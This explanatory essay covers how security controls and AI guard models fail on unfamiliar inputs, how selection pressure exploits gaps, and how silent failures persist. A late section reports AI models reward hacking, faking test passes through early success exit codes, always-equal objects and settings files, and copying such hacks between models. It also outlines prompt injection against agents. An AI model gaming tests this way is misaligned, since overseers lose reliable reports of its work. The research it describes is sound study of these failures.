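Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) went further with a mathematical result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They studied neural network classifiers built from linear steps and the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a score for each label, and a final function, softmax, turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1.

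The theorem concerns what happens when someone takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies all of them by a growing factor α. For almost any x, there is a label k whose confidence approaches 1:

```
e^(f_k(αx)) / (e^(f_1(αx)) + ... + e^(f_K(αx)))  →  1   as α grows
```

Here f_k is the score for label k, and K is the number of labels.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, within each of which every label's score is a linear function of the input. As α grows, the input moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left, and since their number is finite, it eventually stays in one region. There, each label's score is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant. The score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly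 with α, so the softmax confidence for that label approaches 1.

For example, suppose there are two labels, and in this last region the malicious score minus the clean score is 0.8α − 2. At α = 1 the difference is −1.2, so the network labels the input clean with 77% confidence. Scaling the same input up to α = 10 raises the difference to 6, so the network labels it malicious with 99.75% confidence.

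The theorem requires that no two labels have the same linear part in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very mild. It holds for "almost any" input because two labels can tie on exceptional ones. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit, whereas the brightness of a pixel, for instance, has a maximum. Finally, the network must be piecewise linear. Guard models based on modern language models contain operations that aren't, such as attention, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

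It also doesn't establish which label gets the high confidence. In the example, a slope of −0.8 would have produced a confident "clean". A security control built on such a network might block distant inputs in one direction and pass them in another, both with high confidence.

Hein and colleagues tested the effect on image classifiers by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. They then clipped the pixel values to the range a real image can have, where the theorem no longer applies. For each of the four networks, more than 98% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%.

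The results were less extreme for real photographs of things the network was not trained to recognise. A network trained on ten types of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of those types and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence split evenly between the ten labels would be 10% each. The lower average on house numbers gives some help in detecting them, but someone who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would miss many of them.

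When Hein and colleagues also trained the network to be unsure about noise, its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on photographs of other everyday objects and animals it stayed at 76%. They proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, approaches an even split between labels far from its training data, because its scores depend on the distance to known examples. But a control that can only pass or block an input still has to do one or the other when its two labels get 50% each.

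### Malware detectors tested on later files

Malware detectors encounter unfamiliar inputs over time because attackers change their programs to add functions or avoid detection, and ordinary software changes as well. Researchers call this concept drift.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a case from work by Chen and colleagues. An Android malware classifier trained on one year of data had an F1 score of 0.99, which fell to 0.76 after six months.

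F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. It is twice their product divided by their sum, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. A single F1 score does not show whether a classifier's errors are missed malware or false alarms. A classifier with an F1 of 0.76 might catch only 61% of the malware and let the rest through, without ever raising a false alarm, or it might catch all the malware while 39% of its alarms are false.

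Alharbi and Syed also cite evidence that ignoring when files appeared inflates evaluation results. If researchers split several years of files at random, the training set will contain files newer than some of the test files, including close relatives of those test files. A detector in real use cannot train on files that have not yet appeared.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared old and fresh training data using 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, dated between 2005 and 2020. The researchers sorted each family by date into batches of 50 and trained classifiers to tell the families apart. They either trained one classifier on the first batch and used it to label samples from all the later ones, or trained a new classifier for every batch. Each classifier learned from 60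 samples, so the new ones had newer data but the same amount of it. Retraining made classification much more accurate, and most of the gain remained when the researchers retrained only after a statistical test detected drift.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retraining. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each classifier's settings on test samples from its own batch. They then measured each new classifier's accuracy on those same samples, whereas the old classifier had this advantage only on the first batch. The experiment shows that training data goes out of date, but because every sample was malware, it doesn't measure how many malicious files would have passed as clean.

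### Guard models on unfamiliar tasks and formats

Developers train most guard models on chats, where the guard reads a person's request or an AI system's answer. Companies now also use AI agents, which use tools to send email, move money or edit files. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in a web page or message, and an agent that reads it may follow it as if it came from the user.

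Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta. It missed 15% of a curated set of policy violations and 46% of the injected instructions. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%. A company that judged the guard by its false alarms would not have seen that it missed about three times as large a share of the harmful inputs in the second test.

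The 46% comes from only 35 injected instructions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%. The guard was also given each instruction without the user's request or the document it came from. This matters because "transfer this money" is harmless if the account holder wrote it and harmful if it came from a stranger's web page. Ray measured how much the source matters with 123 pairs of identical agent actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. When given the source, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 97% of the pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56%, barely better than chance. Some of Llama Guard's misses may therefore reflect missing information, which training could not supply.

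The format of an input can matter as much as its content. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on step-by-step logs of agents' actions. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.07. If every log it flagged was truly unsafe, it caught fewer than 4% of the unsafe ones. False alarms could explain such a low score only if unsafe logs were very rare in the test. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 0.10 on the logs, compared with 0.66 to 0.86 on ordinary requests and answers.

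Qwen3Guard's confidence was also misleading. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a guard was and how often it was right. Qwen3Guard's gap was between 2 and 9 percentage points on requests and answers, but 49 on agent logs. Every openly available guard they tested had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would be relying on a number that stops being informative when the format changes.

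The same study gives good evidence that the cause was the training data rather than a general inability to recognise the harm. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and agent logs. Ordinary further training on these raised the small Qwen3Guard's F1 on the agent logs from 0.10 to 0.47. A method that also rewarded the guard for treating different versions of the same case alike raised it to 0.66, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Performance on requests and answers hardly changed. The training logs were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard would work on entirely new tools or kinds of harm.

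A guard can also misjudge a question it would normally judge correctly if something unfamiliar surrounds the question. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before the model answers. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested how this affects five guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. They gave each guard 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia.

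The passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the questions on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct "unsafe" into a wrong "safe". Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the harmful questions. About nine in ten of its changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

She and her colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, many of which sound alarming. The verdict changed on about 14% of them, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse, and most corrected a false positive. Harmless passages therefore pushed the guards towards "safe" on both kinds of question, which made the guards more accurate on harmless questions and less accurate on harmful ones.

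She and her colleagues suggest two explanations. The guards may associate encyclopedia-style text with safety, or a more complicated input may leave them uncertain, and they return "safe" when uncertain. In the second case, "safe" would be a default verdict, though nobody wrote it into the code. They did not test either explanation. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in most cases, but for four of the five guards it increased the share of changes that were for the worse.

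### Errors towards blocking

Not every guard model fails by letting harmful requests through. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, and on English versions of the same requests. They used a language model to generate local scenarios and to write two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language.

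Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53% or less, averaged over the safe and unsafe labels. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, because about half of the set is harmful. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard, a guard from academic researchers, tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. All the guards were tested on the same unfamiliar languages, so the language alone does not determine the default verdict.

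Training again helped. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on an expanded version of their data, and it performed about as well as a guard more than 30 times its size. They also found that language models often fail to help with harmful requests in these languages because their answers are too garbled to be useful, not because they recognise the harm. Some protection therefore comes from the models' poor command of the languages, much as websites' strict parsing stopped many of the malformed requests that got past web firewalls. This protection will presumably fade as the models improve.

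False positives are also common in English. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito. It also averaged each guard's F1 over six other sets that mix harmful and harmless text.

| Guard model | Harmless but alarming questions flagged | Average F1 on mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | 0.36 |
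| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 0.78 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23% | 0.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 0.70 |

ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, has the fewest false positives here, but its low F1 suggests that it passes most harmful text at the usual threshold of 50%. Granite Guardian 2B, from IBM, flags nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic would be lower. Still, anyone who uses one of these guards without testing it on their own traffic could end up passing harmful text or flagging harmless questions.

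Lek and colleagues blame the way developers train guards. Training teaches a guard to separate two sets of examples, which it can do using any feature that differs between them, even a single phrase. When they gave guards requests a little at a time, many guards' unsafe scores jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even in a harmless question about a fictional character. Relying on such phrases could also explain why guards miss harmful requests that contain none of them. The experiments support this explanation more directly for false alarms than for misses.

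The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, works more like the naive Bayes filter. It estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then picks the label under which the text is more probable. This gave it the highest average F1 in the comparison and fewer false positives than the other guards with similar scores. But the verdict depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so a text that is improbable under both labels still gets one of them.

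Not every guard gets worse outside its training domain. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard trained to check whether an agent's proposed actions comply with a written policy. It let through 8.2% of violations in the domains it was trained on and 7.9% in others. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an agent with the policy in its instructions, committed violations in 15% and 13% of the test episodes, respectively. Both sets of domains come from the same benchmark, so the unfamiliar cases probably had much the same form as the training data, with a policy followed by a proposed action. Llama Guard 3 did not have this advantage when it was applied to agent logs instead of chats.

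## How selection pressure moves harmful inputs into the gap

The classifiers in the last section mostly met unfamiliar inputs by accident, because a language was rare in the training data or a format was new. But attackers notice what gets through and send more of it. This is an example of selection pressure, which is any process that repeats or rewards whatever passes the control. Selection pressure increases the share of harmful inputs that the control cannot judge, even if nobody involved knows why an input passed. An operator therefore cannot measure that share once and accept it as a roughly fixed loss.

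### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Strathern's better-known wording from 1997, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in their glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The operator of a security control wants to let in only safe inputs, but can select them only by a measure of safety, the pass verdict.

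*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Every filter has this problem to some degree, since a few harmful messages will land just on the passing side of the threshold by chance.

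In the extremal variant, the measure works over the range where people have observed it and fails outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage.

The causal variant occurs when the people in charge change the measure without changing what it stands for, as when a teacher raises everyone's grades. CircleCI's abandoned plan to report skipped jobs as successes would have done this, because projects would have shown more successful checks without running more checks.

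In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

The extremal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law matter most for default verdicts. A "pass" is decent evidence of safety for inputs like those the control was built to judge but poor evidence for other inputs, so an attacker gains by using those other inputs. Manheim and Garrabrant list this combination of extremal and adversarial effects as one of the ways an adversary can make a measure fail.

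El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how common very large differences between measure and goal are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing harder on the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage, and long tails make the strong form more likely. The result applies to a two-valued verdict only by analogy, but a control that passes every file it cannot open is wrong about all the harmful ones among them, which is about as large an error as a verdict can make.

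### A model of repeated attempts

Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as one kind of selection pressure. Each generation of inputs descends from those that got through in the previous one. A small model of this process gives an idea of how fast a gap can fill.

Suppose a control catches d = 95% of the harmful inputs it recognises and passes all the others it receives, which start as u = 2% of harmful attempts. Attackers make 10,000 attempts per round. After the first round, they copy the inputs that passed in the previous round, in the same proportions. This example is separate from the gateway in the first section, where 95% was the overall catch rate.

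In the first round, all 200 unrecognised inputs pass, as do 490 of the 9,800 recognised ones. That makes 690 passes, of which 200, or 29%, are unrecognised. The second round therefore starts at 29%. In general:

```
u' = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − d))
```

The top of the fraction is the unrecognised inputs that pass, and the bottom is everything that passes.

| Round | Unrecognised share of attempts | Blocked | Passed | Catch rate |
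|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9,310 | 690 | 93% |
| 2 | 29% | 6,746 | 3,254 | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 1,037 | 8,963 | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 58 | 9,942 | 0.6% |

The control has not changed and still catches 95% of the inputs it recognises, so a test on familiar attacks would give the same result in every round. But the number of blocked inputs falls from 9,310 to 58, which a security team could easily mistake for a decline in attacks.

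In terms of odds, each round multiplies the ratio of unrecognised to recognised attempts by 1/(1 − d), which is 20 here. With d = 99% the factor is 100, and unrecognised inputs are already the majority in round two. With d = 50% the factor is only 2, and they don't become the majority until round seven. Better detection of familiar attacks therefore speeds up the move away from them. It raises the catch rate at the start, but in the long run the catch rate goes to zero for any d above zero.

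The unrecognised share grows whenever the control passes unrecognised inputs at a higher rate than recognised ones, even if it blocks some of them. The factor is the first rate divided by the second. In Ray's tests of Llama Guard 3, it was about 3 for injected instructions compared with ordinary policy violations. Starting from 2%, injected instructions would make up most attempts by round five. This assumes an attacker can swap one kind of attack for the other, which is often false because the two serve different purposes.

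If the control instead blocks whatever it does not recognise, it catches 9,510 attempts in the first round, 200 more than before. No unrecognised input passes, so attackers have none to copy, and the catch rate stays at 95% in every later round. The improvement over the original control grows from two percentage points in the first round to more than 94 by the fourth.

This result depends on the generous assumption that each copy of a recognised attack has an independent 5% chance of passing. Many controls instead give the same input the same verdict every time. If the 490 recognised attacks that passed would all pass again, copying them would bring the catch rate to zero in round two under either default. Blocking by default closes the widest gap, which attackers can exploit without searching for it, but defenders still have to find and repair the narrower ones.

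### What slows the shift

The model also assumes that an attack works equally well in any form, but the forms that a control cannot read are often awkward for the victim too. For example, many people won't bother with an attachment that needs a password. The advantage of getting through can outweigh much of this loss. If the unreadable version of an attack worked on only a tenth as many recipients, and attackers copied attacks in proportion to their results, the odds would still double every round (20 × 0.1 = 2).

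Senders in the model can retry without penalty, whereas a real sender may lose an account or a domain name after too many blocked messages. These losses slow down attackers who are still looking for a gap, but do little to those who have found one, because their messages now get through.

The assumption that defenders never respond fails most clearly. In the 2000s, for example, junk mail filters had become good at judging text, so spammers put their advertisements into pictures. According to *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006. In iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006*, David Mayer, a product manager at the security company IronPort, explained that "people stick with what works" and said the company had counted 5% in October 2005 and 33% in January 2007.

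Image spam worked because it gave text filters no words to analyse. In Computerwoche's *Image spam now in the billions*, a specialist named Ducklin pointed out that any filter relying only on text will struggle with such messages, including Bayesian filters. The naive Bayes filter in the previous section would pass a message without words on its starting estimate alone. Blocking every such message was not an easy solution, because many companies sent legitimate mail full of images, as Ducklin also noted.

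Filters then began to catch up. Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007) reported that IronPort's figure had fallen to about 20% by June 2007, from 33% two months earlier. Mayer added that spammers' use of other techniques had risen to make up for the decline.

IronPort's figures also give a rough idea of how fast spammers switched to images. The odds of a spam message being an image rose about ninefold in the fifteen months from October 2005 to January 2007. That is less than the increase in a single round of the model, so defenders had far more time to respond than the table suggests.

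Delivery methods kept changing in 2026. Among phishing messages, which try to steal passwords, Microsoft tracks those that lead to a fake login page behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated scanners out. The most common way to deliver them was an HTML attachment in January, an SVG image file in February and a PDF in March. Microsoft interprets these changes as senders experimenting to see which formats best got past email defences. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that PDFs accounted for 63% of these attacks in April and only 22% in June, by which time links in the message itself had become the most common method.

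So no format took over for good, although one would in the model. But both reports count only what Microsoft detected, so a format that got past every check would not appear in them.

Some attackers stopped using email. By the end of June 2026, malicious calls over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Teams traffic typically bypasses mail gateways, so the gateway never checks these calls.

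### Whether attackers really probe

Most attackers may not be this systematic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses trained classifiers that look for intrusions in network traffic. Researchers have devised many ways to fool these classifiers by calculating which small change to an input would lower its score the most. But the paper cites an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever having evaded intrusion detection this way. Outsiders cannot see inside the classifier and usually cannot query it. The paper describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attacks.

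Microsoft's data on email fraud supports the same conclusion. In these messages, someone poses as a boss or supplier to get money or documents. Generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?" made up 82–84% of the opening messages in the first quarter of 2026 and 87–92% in the second. If the fraudsters were constantly testing filters, their openings would probably vary more. But such a message contains no link or attachment, so a scanner has very little to find. On June 1, 2026, one automated campaign of this type reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours, and its messages also passed the standard checks on the sender's domain. The fraudsters may be keeping their approach because it already works.

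The model applies even to attackers who change their inputs blindly, as long as they repeat the changes that pass. It also matters when only a few attackers learn. Suppose one in ten behaves as in the model and the rest never change their methods. By round four the overall catch rate has fallen from 93% to 84%, which many operators would find tolerable. But the number of harmful inputs that pass has more than doubled, from 690 to about 1,615, and the adaptive tenth sent about three fifths of them.

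Attackers can also pay others to do the testing. In May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains that sold tools for getting malicious software past virus scanners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. One kind of service disguised a program, and another checked whether antivirus products would detect it. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how criminals disguised their program, tested it, and deployed it only once it went undetected. Dutch police called AVCheck one of the most widely used checking services in the world.

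Phishing has a similar division of labour. At the end of 2025, more than three quarters of the CAPTCHA-protected phishing sites that Microsoft counted ran on one rented platform, Tycoon2FA. Its customers got the evasion methods its developers had built in, without testing anything themselves. This concentration also makes the trade vulnerable. After Microsoft and Europol disrupted Tycoon2FA in March 2026, no replacement of comparable size appeared, and monthly attacks of this kind fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June. The takedown was probably not the only cause, but Microsoft considers it a significant one.

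On balance, the objection is a good reason to expect the shift to be slower and messier than in the table, but not to rule it out.

### Staff and vendors

Users who mean no harm also select for whatever passes. Suppose the gateway blocks a spreadsheet that an employee is sending to a client. The employee puts it in an encrypted archive, which goes through, and tells the rest of the office. Soon much ordinary business travels in a form the gateway cannot read. Harmful messages in that form no longer stand out, and blocking it would now disrupt much more legitimate work.

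Manheim and Garrabrant link this sort of behaviour to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The spreadsheet example is a prediction from that law, not a measured effect.

Vendors also apply selection pressure when they keep the changes that raise their product's score on a public test. Inputs missing from the test then get little attention. A vendor can even gain from behaviour it would not want to advertise. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, an AI model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history, which the test had left accessible.

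### AI systems scored on a pass signal

Selection by a pass signal is also a standard way to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic scorer (the control) rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Retries take only computing time, and developers may leave the scorer unchanged for a whole training run. The assumptions of easy retries and an unchanging control therefore fit training much better than crime.

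Scorers also have default verdicts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. One, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The right response is to refuse and leave the booking database alone, so the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success.

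An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It passed 6% of the retail tasks, where fewer requests were impossible. In another benchmark, WebArena, the correct answer to some questions is "N/A", and the language model grading the answers accepted an empty reply.

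Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in how they judged success, though not all the errors favoured the agent. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of its 46 web browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed since its release. The scorer could no longer detect what it checked for, so it marked correct work as failed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

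The researchers wrote the do-nothing agent to test the scorer, so it doesn't show that any developer's agent had learned to do nothing. Wang and colleagues extended this approach with a program that searches benchmarks for ways to score without doing the work. It scored nearly perfectly on nine of the ten benchmarks they audited without solving a single task. Repeated rounds of searching and repair then cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound.

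Models may also find such gaps by themselves. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately, but calls it entirely plausible that later ones would. Wang and colleagues report that by 2025 the evaluator METR had observed reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 30% of evaluation runs. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reinforcement learning on programming tasks can bring out reward hacking in a model that already knows how the test program works.

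Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, followed that design with four smaller models. They trained each on 1,461 difficult programming problems and rewarded it mainly when a standard test program reported a pass. A submission could get a false pass in three known ways: ending the test run early with the exit code for success, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, or including a settings file that changes the reported results. The first works because the test program passes submissions by default. It reports failure only if it has recorded one, so a run that stops before the first failure looks like a success, just as the broken commit guard looked like a clean search.

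Hu and colleagues also ran every submission through a stricter scorer that played no part in training. This scorer calls the solution directly, compares its answer with the expected one, and records a failure if no answer comes back. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passed the ordinary test, failed the strict one, and contained one of the three known tricks.

In one version of the experiment, the model's instructions described the tricks. Passes on the ordinary test rose during training, while passes on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. In the other version, the models had only read documents about the test environment beforehand, and the instructions didn't mention cheating, but all four still learned to hack. Different models settled on different tricks, perhaps because training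 reinforces whatever happens to pass first, though Hu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The experiment favoured hacking in some ways. The researchers supplied the knowledge of the test environment, and the problems were so hard for these models that they rarely passed honestly. The strict scorer also had a gap. For two of the models, most strict passes came from programs with the test-case answers written into them.

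Hacks also spread between models without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models examples of a trained hacker's passing programs for different problems, then had them write their own. With five examples from one of the hackers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a confirmed hack 74% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 16% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever. With ten examples, GPT-5.5 produced a hack on 0.4% of first attempts, but when an attempt failed and it could try again with the error report, it produced one in 25% of cases.

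The researchers derived a condition for when hacks spread along a chain of models, each learning from the passing programs of the one before. Let x be the share of passing programs that contain a hack. If x is small, a model that looks at k examples has a chance of about kx of seeing a hack. Say it then copies the hack with probability a, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability s. Hacked passes then occur at a rate of about kxa and honest ones at about s, so the share of hacks changes from x to Rx, where

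```
R = k·a / s
```

Hacks die out if R is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. With k = 5 and a = 10%, for example, a model that solves 80% of problems has R = 0.6, and one that solves 20% has R = 2.5. Hacks mostly faded when Hu and colleagues used the full set of problems because honest passes diluted them, but they persisted in several chains on problems that the model could solve no more than half the time. In one chain on hard problems, hacks became more common even after the original hacker had left. The copied code had picked up comments justifying the trick, and these became more persuasive over time.

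A pass signal can also mislead whoever assigns the work. Hu and colleagues had coordinating models choose which of four coders should do each task. The coordinators could see each coder's earlier programs and record of passes, and the hacker's record looked good. Several coordinators chose the hacker more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model, though the coordinators never hacked anything themselves.

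Adding a second model to review each program stopped most of the hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. When the researchers told the reviewers that a program had passed the original test, most reviewers let more hacks through.

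## Why a control that passes everything looks healthy

In the last section's model of repeated attempts, the control blocked fewer and fewer inputs, which could be mistaken for a decline in attacks. A control that stops working altogether looks even better, because it produces no alerts, and therefore no false positives, and traffic may move faster without inspection.

Saltzer argued that people complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful access, so users are unlikely to report the fault. If the mail gateway passed every message, its users would receive the ordinary mail it used to block by mistake. Some of the harmful messages would cause trouble, but often weeks later, and the victims might never connect it with the gateway.

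### What an operator can infer from silence

A period without alerts can mean either that there was nothing to report or that the control is dead, meaning that it passes everything. The probability of each explanation can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation requires the chance that the control was already dead when the quiet period began and the rate at which a working control would raise alerts.

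Suppose the chance is 5% and a live control would alert once every two weeks on average, at random times. In four weeks it would raise two alerts on average, so its chance of raising none is e^(−2), or 13.5%. Out of 1,000 such controls, 50 are dead and silent. Of the 950 live ones, about 129 are silent too. A control that has been quiet for four weeks is therefore dead with a probability of 50/179, or 28%. In general:

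```
odds that the control is dead = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^n
n = average number of alerts from a live control in the same period
```

| Quiet period | Live control alerts every two weeks | Live control alerts once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 28% | 5.4% |
| 12 weeks | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 year | almost 100% | 12.5% |
| 3 years | almost 100% | 51% |

The evidence depends only on n. When n reaches about 3, the control is as likely to be broken as working. That takes six weeks at the higher alert rate and almost three years at the lower one. A lack of alerts is therefore least informative where threats are rare, even though a single missed threat may do serious harm.

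The calculation overstates how much an operator can learn from a quiet month, for three reasons. The alert rate usually comes from the control's own history, which is no help if the control has not worked since installation. Attacks also tend to come in campaigns. If the 26 alerts a year came in two or three bursts, a quiet month would be normal and 28% would be too high. Finally, a control that failed yesterday has been silent for only one day because of the failure.

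False alarms count towards n as well. A control that raises one every few days gives its operator regular evidence that it is running, and a team that tunes those alarms away loses some of that evidence. The tuning is usually still worth doing, but the team then needs another way to check that the control is running.

A busy control can stop working for one class of input while its total still looks normal. The gateway blocks 10,490 messages a day, so anyone watching the count would notice a complete stop almost at once. But if an update leaves it unable to open one more type of attachment, and 200 harmful messages a day get through as a result, the count falls by about 2%, which is probably less than it varies from day to day. To detect the failure, an operator would have to do the calculation separately for each class of input, and few logs are detailed enough for that.

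### How long a failure can last

The 5% in the example could come from reliability engineering, where engineers have the same difficulty with equipment that can sit unused for years, such as emergency shutdown valves. They call a failure dangerous if it would stop the equipment from acting when needed, and undetected if normal operation doesn't reveal it. A shutdown valve that sticks open is a dangerous undetected failure, but if it closes by mistake, the plant halts and somebody fixes the valve that day.

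Suppose a control fails at a constant rate λ, and somebody tests it at regular intervals of length T, repairing any failure the test finds. At a time t after a test, the chance that the control is dead is about λt. This rises from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is:

```
share of time the control is blind ≈ λT / 2
```

If a control fails once in five years, λ is 0.2 per year. If it is tested yearly, it is blind for 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 10% of the time. Testing every six months reduces this to 5%, the starting point in the table above, and weekly testing reduces it to about 0.2%.

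The approximation overestimates the share when λT is not small, because λt grows linearly without limit while a probability cannot exceed 1. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). For yearly tests, the exact share is 9.4% and the approximation gives 10%, so the error hardly matters. For tests every five years, the exact share is 37% rather than 50%, and for tests every ten years it is 57% rather than 100%.

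The formula's assumptions can cause larger errors. It assumes that the test reveals every kind of failure and that repair is immediate. An operator who estimates λ from past failures can count only those that somebody noticed. The formula also assumes a steady failure rate, but software tends to fail when something around it changes, such as when an update is installed or an expiry date passes. A control that is blind 10% of the time may also miss more than 10% of the year's attacks, since attackers who find the gap will use it more.

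### An expired certificate at Equifax

The American credit reporting company Equifax had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a kind of electronic credential, to inspect encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, encrypted traffic went through uninspected. *Data Protection*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, describes what followed.

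On May 13, 2017, attackers began exploiting a publicly known flaw in the software behind a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. They sent their commands over encrypted channels that the site already used, so they blended in with normal activity. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases beyond the first three. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the data in small amounts over ordinary encrypted web connections. Encryption happened to take their traffic through the gap, but it was a sensible way to hide in any case, and nothing suggests that they knew about the certificate.

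The attack lasted about 76 days. On July 29, during a routine equipment check, an administrator found the problem and replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised commands that were not part of normal operations. This quick discovery is good evidence that working inspection could have revealed the attack much earlier, though somebody would still have had to act on what it showed.

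Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been out of date. GAO says it expired about 10 months before the May 2017 breach, or around July 2016. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which presents a report by the committee's Republican staff, says it had gone 19 months without renewal. Part of the difference may be that the two counts end at different points. By GAO's figure, the certificate had been out of date for about twelve and a half months when the administrator replaced it. If the committee counted up to the replacement, its figure puts the expiry around the end of 2015.

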